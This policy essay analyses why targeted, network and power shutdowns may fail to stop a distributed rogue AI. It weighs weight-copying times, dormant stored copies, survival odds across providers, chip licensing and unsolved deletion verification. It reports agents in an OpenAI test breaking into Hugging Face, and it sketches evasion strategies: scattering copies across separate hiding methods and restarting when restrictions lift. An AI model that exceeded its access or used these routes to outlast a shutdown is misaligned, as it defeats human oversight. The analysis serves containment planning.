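# Why partial shutdowns of computing and networks may not stop a distributed AI

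## What would a shutdown have to take away from a rogue AI?

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developers and users. Governments might try to stop one by shutting off the data centers it runs in, the internet links it uses or, at the extreme, a whole country's electricity. This would probably work against a system in a single known building. A distributed AI is harder to stop because it runs or is stored on many machines in different places, so losing one of them does not end it.

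No government has had to shut down a rogue AI. The closest anyone has come is rehearsal. In the exercises behind *Infinite Potential*, run by the US research organization RAND, participants played a committee of the National Security Council and were asked to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A real system would need several abilities to get that far. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists acquiring computing resources, copying itself to new servers and adapting to shutdown attempts. He adds that a system could have all of these and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

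Most AI today also runs in places that a government could find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute (the processing hardware that AI runs on, and the amount of calculation it provides) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share is approximate because the data miss some owners. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" for an AI confined to data centers, but expect it to be much more difficult once the AI has spread widely across other hardware, such as personal computers. So what a shutdown misses matters only if the AI has already spread.

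### Why a few chips are enough

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Training produces the weights by feeding the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses the weights to turn an input into an output without changing them.

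Training an AI model takes far more GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, than running a copy of it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's GPT-6 Astra as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that running each copy of a leading system took only a few dozen GPUs, while training had commonly taken tens of thousands.

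Training takes more chips than running a copy because it must process the whole body of data, and developers spread that work over as many chips as they can get to finish within months. A running copy processes only the current request. It mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights, so dividing the size of the weights by the memory on each chip gives a rough minimum number of chips. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 554 gigabytes of weights, which would just fit on six cards with 96 gigabytes each. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) reports tests on eight such cards, which ran the model but missed the response-time target at every request rate tried. A smaller model, with 234 gigabytes of weights, met its target on four cards at a low rate of 0.02 calls per second.

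People with less hardware can still run large models if they accept slower output and some loss of quality. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) describes running compressed versions of five open models, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, over a weekend on one borrowed machine with a single GPU. Large models of this type use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of output, so most of the weights could stay in the machine's ordinary memory, which is slower than the GPU's.

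A large model may need more than a few chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card. Most are stored at four bits each, so the file is about 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. The developer recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* notes. The model card also lists a Dell server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible, so the recommendation is probably for serving many users quickly rather than a hard minimum. Even at 64 chips per copy, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have room for over 1,500 copies.

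### What a copy needs, and where

At its own site, a running copy needs its weights, enough compute to run them, and power for the chips and their cooling. A network connection is not on that list. With the cable cut, a copy that sits entirely in one place goes on computing. (A copy split across machines in several places is an exception, since it cannot compute at all without the links that join them.)

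A copy cut off from the network can no longer send its weights to new machines, exchange messages with other copies, or act on anything beyond the equipment at its site. This greatly limits what it can do, because a model's output is only text or code until another system or person acts on it, and most of the harms that people worry about, from breaking into computers to deceiving someone by e-mail, happen somewhere else. Cutting the network does less good if the site contains something dangerous that the copy could control, such as a laboratory or a factory.

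Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) has a longer list of five "survival dependencies": data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He says an AI needs all five to function at global scale, but some of them are enough by themselves for it to survive at a local or regional scale. Production and robots matter mostly over years, because chips fail and new ones have to be made and installed. The existing hardware would mostly last through a shutdown of days or weeks, so the needs that matter most over that period are weights, compute and power.

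The authorities can stop the AI at any one site by removing whichever of these needs is easiest to reach. For example, they can cut the power without knowing anything about the weights. But the AI survives if the shutdown misses even one site.

The chance of stopping every site falls quickly as the number of sites grows. If an AI runs at *n* sites, and a shutdown stops each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them all is *pⁿ*. With *p* at 99%, that is about 37% for 100 sites and about 0.004% for 1,000. Real failures would not be independent, because a shutdown that misses one site in an uncooperative country will probably miss nearby sites too. For a given *p*, this clustering raises the chance of stopping every site, but never above *p*, which is 99% in this example.

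In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an off switch works only if someone can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt them without creating a greater hazard. Spreading across many machines makes the second condition especially hard to meet. Isolation boundaries and coordinated shutdown procedures can still preserve control of a distributed system, they argue, if they cover the whole process, including whatever continues after individual parts stop.

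### Leaks and residual capacity

A leak is any route by which the AI keeps running, keeps communicating or comes back despite a shutdown. The arithmetic above treats all leaks alike, which is too pessimistic if the aim is to limit harm, because an AI with one site left can usually do much less harm than an AI with a thousand.

Residual capacity, the share of the AI's computing power still running after the shutdown, captures part of that difference. Counting the surviving sites can give a misleading estimate of it. If 1,000 sites are equal in size and ten survive, residual capacity is 1%. If the sites differ in size and the ten survivors include the largest, it could be 30%.

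In Epoch AI's simple model of AI output, an AI with 1% of its compute can do about 1% as much work. The model treats output as *g(T)* × *I*, where *T* is training compute and *I* is the compute available for inference. Once training is over, *g(T)* stays fixed, so half the chips run half the copies and do half the work. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's total compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with roughly half of its compute that year going to inference. A rogue AI reduced to a few eight-chip machines could not do anything close to that much work.

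It is reasonable to assume that an AI's output falls in proportion to its computing power for bulk work, such as running thousands of frauds at once, but less so for acts that need only one copy and some time. Residual capacity, the computing power the AI still has after a shutdown, also leaves out dormant copies, which are stored sets of weights that nobody is running. A shutdown could therefore bring residual capacity to zero and still leave copies that could be run later.

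### Four aims of a shutdown

Officials might order a shutdown to stop a rogue AI from acting on the world, to stop it from spreading to new machines, to stop its copies from coordinating, or to remove it altogether. A single measure can achieve one of these goals and fail at another.

Suppose two warehouses each contain a running copy of a rogue AI. If the authorities cut every network link to both, the copies can no longer spread, coordinate, or affect anything outside the buildings. They are still running, though, and could plan or write software to use after reconnection. If the authorities cut the electricity instead, and neither building has backup power, all activity stops at once. But disks keep their contents without power, so the weights survive and the copies can start again when the electricity returns.

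Gruetzemacher builds his response plan around this difference. Containment, the first step, stops an ongoing incident by cutting the infrastructure the AI depends on, and he says that "survival in a contained state is permissible". Neutralization, the second step, removes the threat so that services can return safely. The first three aims belong to containment and the fourth is neutralization. He writes that a government that lifts its measures before neutralizing the AI "essentially resets the clock" to the conditions before containment. The plan is untested, and it does not cover detection, which means finding out that an AI has gone rogue and where it is running.

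Containment could in principle last forever. Gruetzemacher describes a world that restores its power but either leaves its networks and consumer devices disconnected or replaces the hardware. He calls indefinite containment the only surefire way to end the threat, but doubts that anyone would choose it unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. That seems right, because a modern economy loses so much with each day offline. In practice, then, a government would eventually have to decide whether the AI was gone.

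That decision would rest on weak evidence. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model across many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and a copy could have left the developer's machines before anyone began watching. His main concern is one state proving deletion to another, but a government checking for its own purposes would face much the same difficulty. Even after confirming that it had wiped every copy it found, it would have no direct way to confirm that there were no others.

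The takedown of Emotet by police in several countries in January 2021 is a real case of containment without neutralization. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected over the preceding nine months. Foreign police working with the FBI replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with their own file, which the infected machines were due to download as a routine update. The file cut the operators off from those machines, so the operation achieved the aim of stopping coordination. The police later carried out a mass uninstall.

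*Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) describes how researchers found new e-mails from a revived Emotet botnet on November 15, 2021. The gang had set up new command servers and was relying on another criminal group, TrickBot, for its first foothold, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. The comparison with a rogue AI is loose because Emotet had human operators, and enough of them evidently stayed free to rebuild it. A rogue AI with no human helpers would need a surviving copy of its weights and a machine to run them on. The takedown still gave defenders about ten months in which researchers saw no new Emotet activity.

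## What does switching off chosen data centers miss?

A targeted shutdown means switching off chosen facilities, such as named data centers or cloud regions (the groups of data centers from which a provider serves one area), while the rest of the country keeps its electricity and internet. It is the obvious first step because it does far less damage than a blanket shutdown and targets the places that hold most of the hardware. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centers. He gives no number, but ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI credits five companies, all American, with 71% of the world's AI compute, so the US government has some legal power over the owners of most of the hardware, even where the buildings are abroad.

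Other owners hold the remaining 29%, and a rogue AI would need very little of it. One thousandth of the compute Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 would be about 1,700 H100 chips, enough for about 200 eight-chip servers. Barnett expects the number of chips outside the large sites to grow unless governments intervene, even if most compute stays easy to track.

A targeted shutdown has five steps. Someone has to detect that an AI has gone rogue, identify the machines it is running on, get the authority to act, cut the machines' power or access, and confirm that the AI has stopped. If any step fails at a site, the AI keeps running there. Suppose each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent. The authorities would then stop the AI at any one site about 77% of the time. If it were running at ten sites, they would stop it at all of them only about 8% of the time.

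### Detecting the AI

Developers are the most likely to notice first, because they can watch what their own models do. Anthropic, for example, uses AI monitors to look for sabotage by other AIs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, over ten trials, the monitor never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks and caught only eight every time. These results come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so current monitoring may well be better.

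A developer's monitoring is also little use once a copy is running on someone else's machines. Detection then depends on somebody noticing what the copy does, probably a victim or a cloud provider that sees a customer behaving unusually. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, which would leave little time for detection.

### Identifying the machines

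*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracing a rogue AI through its IP address (the number that identifies a device or connection on the internet), perhaps with help from tools that recognize AI-written text. In the optimistic case, the AI is running in a few data centers that are easy to find and shut off. In the pessimistic case, many copies are running on consumer hardware or hijacked computers, and finding them all could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

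An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how long identification can take. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off, when agents in the tests reached the public internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test problems. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

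| Date (2026) | What happened and who noticed |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and on-call responders advise that they need not stop it. |
| July 5 | After an internal server fails, staff discover that someone has gained administrator-level control of it. They take it offline and rebuild it. The tests resume on July 7. |
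| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses a security incident. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the incident affects OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI, at 12:03 UTC, leads staff to begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
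| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |
| July 23 | By this date, staff report that they have shut down everything running on the research model's family, and they have locked down the weights. |
| July 29 | Staff find and shut down one more version of the model, which had been getting little traffic. |

OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for 12 days before the company linked them to the break-in. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it did not know that its models were the intruders. Two days later, separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered an alert, so agents that had left those systems alone might have gone unnoticed for longer. The two companies then made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding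 to the break-in.

OpenAI overlooked one version of the model for six days after the rest were reportedly off, in a case that should have been easy to contain. It owned the models, had records of what its agents had done, and could stop the tests without asking anyone's permission. OpenAI does not report any weights leaving the company, so investigators apparently had no escaped copies to look for. The company contained the activity by ending the tests, removing the accounts that the agents had created, cutting the research environment's outside access, rebuilding the affected systems and moving the weights into restricted storage.

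An outside investigator would have had a harder time tracing the agents' activity. Some of it passed through an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, so IP addresses could have led the investigator there first.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios reports that staff must now pause flagged activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes should make a repeat inside OpenAI much easier to catch, but they would not help find a copy that had already moved elsewhere.

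### Machines that are on no list

An AI that rented chips under a false name could be hard to find even in a well-known data center. The provider could quickly suspend the account if it knew which one the AI was using, but a rogue copy answering requests can look much like any other customer's model. Without identifying the account, the provider would have to shut down the whole region, along with every other service that depends on it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis propose stricter identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms. Such checks would make false accounts harder to open, though a person working on the AI's behalf might still pass them.

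Companies, universities and individuals also own small clusters of their own. In the international agreement that Barnett discusses, governments would bring clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers. This suits an agreement about training, which takes large clusters. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters able to run it, and he thinks this might be prohibitively difficult. (METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has also argued that hidden clusters would be hard to shut down.)

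Most owners of private clusters would presumably want a rogue AI off their machines as much as the government would. A public warning about what to look for could help them find it on machines that no official had listed. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest a related measure, publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AIs.

Owners of smuggled chips are less likely to come forward, because reporting the AI would mean admitting to the smuggling. Barnett says that smuggled chips may also lack the formal records that investigators would otherwise use, including those used for financial intelligence and supply-chain tracking. A rogue AI would still have to rent the chips, break into them or find an owner willing to help.

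A government presumably knows where its own military data centers are, and their operators have good reason to remove a rogue AI. But other governments might have to trust that the AI was not running there. Barnett notes that states may keep large numbers of AI chips at sensitive military sites and refuse to include them in any tracking. They might also stockpile chips if they expected international restrictions.

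### Getting permission, cutting off and checking

Even after finding a machine, a government needs a law or a willing owner to switch it off within its own borders. Gruetzemacher writes that a response abroad would require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of uncooperative states, but he has in mind a lasting agreement on AI development, where there is time for pressure to work. During an emergency, the AI can copy itself elsewhere while governments negotiate.

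Gruetzemacher's plan includes agreements, negotiated in advance, for several countries to shut systems down simultaneously. He proposes them for accidental incidents, in which no AI is deliberately resisting control. Simultaneous shutdown would matter even more against an AI that was resisting, because switching off some sites first would warn the copies at the others.

At each site, the authorities can suspend an account, disconnect the network or cut the power. Suspending an account does the least harm to other customers, but it requires the provider to act promptly and its control systems to still be working. Cutting the network leaves the AI's copy running, and so does cutting the outside power if the site has backup generators.

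Confirming that a known machine is off is the easiest part of verifying a shutdown. Barnett describes how states could, as a last resort, reassure rivals by powering down or physically disconnecting their chips and letting foreign inspectors check. The inspectors can be nearly certain that the machines in the room are off, but they learn nothing about whether copies of the AI are running elsewhere.

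### From one data center to very many

Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that a government could deal with an escaped AI gradually, shutting down one data center, then a second and a third as it found more copies. He sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 responses are limited to a single facility, and often the developer can handle them alone. Class 1 responses restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or large parts of a network. Class 2 responses are emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as electricity.

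He expects the step from shutting down one data center to imposing wider restrictions to be "significantly discontinuous". An incident that requires shutting down more than one site would probably involve a distributed AI or many AI agents acting together, and in either case there is little reason to expect only two or three sites to be involved. An AI that can rent servers from one provider can probably rent them from several, and each new copy can help set up more.

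This seems right for an AI small enough to run on common hardware, but a larger one might spread more slowly. If each copy needs 64 of the latest chips, few places can host it, and a sudden order for that many might attract attention. An AI could also be short of money or fail at most of its attempts to copy itself. So shutting down three or four sites might be enough, but a government that planned only for that would be taking a large risk.

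A targeted shutdown therefore has its best chance early on. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI has gained independence but has not yet set up redundant copies. The AI still relies on computers and networks that investigators can identify. Afterwards, Class 1 measures may fail, because they are based on the assumption that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. He says responders must check this assumption whenever an AI is working against them, since it may have moved to consumer systems or other equipment that such measures do not easily reach.

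### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

A bill in the US Congress would give the government clearer authority to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference on their systems, cut off users and shut the systems down.

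The rules would apply to an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, a company offers it to others, and that company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days of learning of them. These include an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown, gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend.

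Once the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to respond in proportion, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime, and violations could cost it up to $20 million a day. After the company confirmed that it had complied, the department would have to verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection or other forensic review.

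This would help a good deal with authority and confirmation, at least for systems that large companies run themselves, but much less with identification. The bill's emergency orders go to the company responsible for the system, and that company cannot switch off a copy on a server it doesn't control. A cloud provider unknowingly hosting a copy, or the owner of a private cluster, would probably fall outside the emergency power unless it also met the bill's tests for a covered company. The 15-day reporting deadline is also long, since an AI might need only a few days to spread.

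An order would also require the company to preserve the model's weights, which investigators need to work out what went wrong. A shutdown under the bill would therefore leave a dormant copy behind. The bill is a tool for containment, and a government would need a separate process to decide when to delete the weights.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the "switch" would not be physical, and that the government would still rely on private companies to cooperate.

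In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Senator John Kennedy was also due to introduce a kill-switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a vote.

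### Would chips that need a license narrow the gap?

A government could avoid some of the search if AI chips needed permission to run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid operating license. A smuggled chip would then stop when its license ran out, even if nobody knew where it was.

The government could withhold licenses only from the chips that a rogue AI was using, but it would first have to identify them. An AI renting licensed chips under a false name would keep running until somebody found the account. The government could instead withhold licenses from every AI chip at once. This would stop everything running on the licensed hardware, including legitimate work, but leave the electricity and the internet on. It might be a useful option between a targeted shutdown and a blanket one.

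How soon the chips stopped would depend on how often they had to renew their licenses. If they renewed every 30 days, a chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the government stopped issuing licenses. Daily renewal would work faster, but a fault in the licensing system could then halt hospitals' and companies' AI services within a day. The system would also be an obvious target, since anyone who could forge licenses could keep chips running.

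Chips that report their location could help inspectors find smuggled hardware or an undeclared cluster, but they would not reveal whether a rogue AI was running on that hardware. They would add almost nothing for rented capacity, because the provider already knows where its chips are.

Neither idea was close to ready in 2025. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave both location tracking in hardware and on-chip controls over what a chip may do their lowest readiness rating, which they reserve for technology without even working prototypes. Axios reports that versions of the licensing technology already exist, but that the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The two assessments may be closer than they look, since a feature that works for honest customers can still need much more work before it withstands a determined attacker.

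Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all the most advanced ones. This looks feasible because, by Barnett's account, a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. He thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

Those older chips would be the main gap for some years. In July 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis cited a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip needed a license, the unlicensed share would fall to about a tenth in two years, but the number of unlicensed chips would not fall until they wore out or their owners scrapped them. A rule limited to advanced AI chips would also leave out ordinary computers and gaming GPUs.

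## Can copies of a model stored in advance outlast a shutdown?

Stored copies are the leak that a shutdown affects least. Suspending accounts, withholding licenses and cutting power stop machines that are running, but a dormant copy needs no AI chips, electricity or network connection until someone or something starts it. It might be a file on a rented server or on an unplugged drive in a desk.

A shutdown can still stop the AI from making new copies, at least over a network. The number of copies that exist by then depends on how long the AI had beforehand and how long each copy takes to make.

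### How long it takes to copy the weights

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At least one model is now larger. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is slightly larger than it would be at four bits per weight, presumably because some weights take up more. The shortest possible transfer time is the download size divided by the connection speed.

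| Connection speed | 1 terabyte | 1.56 terabytes (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | about 9 days | about 14 days |
| 100 megabits per second | about 22 hours | about 35 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | about 2 hours | about 3.5 hours |

Real transfers take longer because connections rarely run at full speed for days, and many home connections upload much more slowly than they download.

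Someone could also carry the weights by hand. A 1-terabyte drive on a 24-hour journey moves data at about 93 megabits per second, roughly as fast as the middle row of the table, and cutting the internet does not slow it down. Extra drives add very little time. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training a model on rented Nvidia servers. Malaysia was still checking the story that June, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Sending that much data over a 1-gigabit-per-second line would have taken more than a week, and the same drives could have held about 50 copies of Kimi K3. Unlike a network transfer, this route would require a rogue AI to have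 a person's help.

The size of the weights gives developers some protection. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, though it called these controls preliminary. A thief then has to send data for a long time or cause an unusual burst of traffic, and either gives the security team a chance to block the transfer before it finishes. At 10 megabits per second, a 1-terabyte transfer would take about nine days.

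Nine days may not be enough, since OpenAI took 12 days to link its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Limits at the developer also don't help once a model's weights are public, because thousands of people may have downloaded it before anyone considers a shutdown.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AI agents have copied models to other machines in controlled tests. At 100 megabits per second, a single machine would take about 15 months to send out 500 copies of a 1-terabyte model. If every machine that received a copy also sent copies at the same speed, the number would double every 22 hours and pass 500 in a little over eight days. The eight-day estimate is the AI's best case, because it assumes that every attempt works and that nobody notices hundreds of terabytes being transferred.

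### The odds that one copy survives

Suppose there are *n* copies, and each survives the search for them with probability *s*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If *s* is 1%, that chance is about 10% with ten copies, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

In the last case, the authorities find each copy with 99% probability and still miss five on average. To cut the AI's chance of survival to 50%, they would have to find each copy with a probability of about 99.86%. The 500 and the 1% are illustrations, as nobody has had to search for hidden copies of a rogue AI, but for any small *s*, a large enough number of independent copies makes it likely that at least one survives.

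Real copies would probably not fail independently. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause. Bäckström, He and colleagues warn that such failures break the independence assumption in standard calculations of how much redundancy helps. Engineers usually worry about this because it makes backups less reliable than they look, but here it helps the authorities trying to shut the model down.

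The table below covers copies that share a cloud provider. Each copy still has a 1% chance of surviving, but if a provider finds one of the copies it hosts, it finds and deletes them all.

| Where the 500 copies are | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 500 unrelated places | 99.3% |
| Five providers, 100 copies at each | 4.9% |
| One provider | 1% |

The average number of survivors is five in every row, but with a single provider there is a 99% chance that no copies survive and a 1% chance that 500 do.

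Two accidents involving ordinary data show how a single event can destroy many stored copies. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that a 2025 fire at a South Korean government data center destroyed 858 terabytes of work files that nobody had backed up. That much storage could have held 550 copies of Kimi K3, and the fire would have destroyed them all. The Australian pension fund UniSuper kept duplicates of its systems in two Google Cloud locations, but lost both when a configuration mistake led to the deletion of its cloud subscription (UniSuper, 2024). Its backups with a second provider survived and helped it recover. A single deletion can therefore erase copies in many buildings, but it probably won't erase copies held by many companies.

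A shared hiding method has a similar effect. Suppose the authorities have a 90% chance of working out how the AI hid its copies, and that they then find every one. If they fail, each copy has the same 1% chance of surviving as before. The chance that any copy survives drops from 99% to about 10%. Part of this drop occurs because each copy is easier to find, which lowers its chance of surviving to 0.1%. But if 500 copies each had a 0.1% chance and were independent, the chance that at least one survived would still be about 39%. The further drop from 39% to 10% comes from the shared method.

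If the original file was incomplete or damaged, every copy will have the same flaw, and none will run properly, however many survive.

The first copy that investigators find may lead them to the provider, account or hiding method used for many of the others. How hard an AI would be to remove therefore depends more on how many separate ways it stored its copies than on how many copies it made.

### What a stored copy still needs

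A surviving copy of a model's weights can't run without suitable hardware, software to load it, and a person or program to start it. A copy on an unplugged drive may be very hard to find, but someone would have to connect the drive before the model could run. A program set to restart the AI has to be on a machine with power, where the owner or a security tool might find it.

These extra requirements can greatly reduce the AI's chance of outlasting a shutdown. If only one in ten surviving copies ever ran again, that chance with 500 independent copies would fall from 99% to the same 39% as above.

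The risk from a stored copy also depends on what it contains. Weights hold what the model learned in training, but not the instructions, passwords and notes that a particular agent collected while running. If the dangerous behavior came from training, any copy of the weights might repeat it. If it came mainly from the agent's instructions, a copy of the weights alone might start up as an ordinary model with no record of the earlier incident. A government would want to know the source of the behavior before deciding how much effort to spend on finding every file, especially if the public had already downloaded the model.

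Investigators have some ways to search for stored copies. A cloud provider that knows the exact contents of the weight files can check its storage for matches, although this finds only unaltered copies. A terabyte-sized copy would also take up a noticeable share of the disk on most personal computers.

Some copies would also be lost over time. Providers delete files when customers stop paying, and people wipe or throw away old machines. If half of 500 copies disappeared each year, about one would remain after nine years, on average. No country could keep its networks off for that long, but investigators could keep searching after services returned. Defenders' AI systems would presumably improve in the meantime, while the stored model would not.

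### Turning everything back on

A shutdown does more harm to the country each day, while a stored copy needs no power or network connection as long as it stays dormant. The restart problem is that restoring power and networks also restores what the copy needs to run. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions too early resets the clock, which seems right if the shutdown merely paused everything. But if the authorities had used the time to delete most of the copies, close the AI's accounts and fix the security flaws it had used, the AI would restart from a weaker position.

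In his scenario, a rogue AI stores its weights across many consumer devices before the shutdown, along with a way to restart once the restrictions begin to lift. He expects it would need a lot of computation and run very slowly. It might still have learned something from its failed first attempt.

This scenario is hypothetical. The AI would have to prepare in advance without anyone noticing, and enough of the devices would have to survive, come back online and still be accessible. Spreading one copy over many devices also makes that copy fragile. If it needed all of 20 devices, and each had an independent 90% chance of still being available, there would be only about a 12% chance that the whole copy was usable. Still, the recovery would be an awkward time for the authorities, because a hidden copy could get its first opportunity to run just as normal life began to return.

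Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode", in which they run diagnostics until the authorities have verified that the threat is gone. He thinks AI data centers might need a version designed for this purpose. He also suggests that a government that had cut the power but not the networks might disconnect the networks before turning the power back on. A copy that started up when the power returned would then be unable to reach other machines.

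Safe mode would work best in data centers, where a few operators control many machines and can inspect the disks before allowing anything on them to run. It would be much harder to impose on millions of privately owned computers, and a startup check cannot examine disconnected drives.

He says replacing the network and computing equipment could give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. Besides the cost, the problem is that organizations that replace their computers usually want their old data back, and the backups could contain a dormant copy. New hardware would help only if somebody checked the old files before restoring them.

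Gruetzemacher also considers using a "hunter/killer" AI, an idea he takes from a 2025 RAND report by Vermeer. It would look for copies of the rogue AI on the systems they had spread to and delete them. Vermeer proposed it for containment, but Gruetzemacher thinks it would be more useful for neutralization, because it could not cut off a rogue AI's infrastructure quickly. He warns that the hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so the government would have to worry about both. Even a very good hunter could search only the machines it could reach.

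### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

All of these plans require someone to decide that the AI is gone, but verifying deletion is an unsolved problem. Barnett writes that even with tamper-proof logs of the whole training process, someone might extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers what a chip is processing from physical signals such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. If the weights were shared with a limited group, authorities might be able to stop its members from passing them on, but could hardly verify that nobody had already done so.

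Copying a file leaves the original unchanged. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019), Broadbent and Islam point out that this makes it impossible to prove that ordinary encrypted data has been deleted. A person who receives a file can copy it first and then delete the original in front of witnesses. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains that a deletion certificate for ordinary data can show at most that one copy is gone.

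Proving that a single device has erased its memory is much easier. In one approach, a trusted computer tells the device to fill its memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else, and then send back a proof that depends on the data. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven such methods on three small devices and found them feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds.

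The largest of those devices had 440 kilobytes of memory, less than a two-millionth of what a 1-terabyte model needs. The test's other limits matter more than size. The trusted computer has to know how much memory it is testing, and most older methods also assume that the device cannot get outside help. Newer ones time the device's replies to detect such help. No version of the test would reveal that someone had copied the contents onto another drive the day before.

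Quantum encryption could in principle get around the copying problem, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam showed that a recipient could prove they had deleted a message encoded this way, so that they could not read it even if they later obtained the key. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) proposes letting a customer with only ordinary equipment upload the data, but the server that stores it must still be quantum. Quantum encryption would not help with a rogue AI that had already been running, because the weights must exist as ordinary data to run on today's chips, and anyone with access can copy that data.

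A government might do better to check which models are running than to try to prove that an old one no longer exists. *ZK-APEX* (2025) develops a version of this approach for models that must forget particular training data. A device uses cryptographic proofs to show that its answers come from the approved, updated model. The method does not cover physically deleting the old weights, which the paper treats as a separate hard problem.

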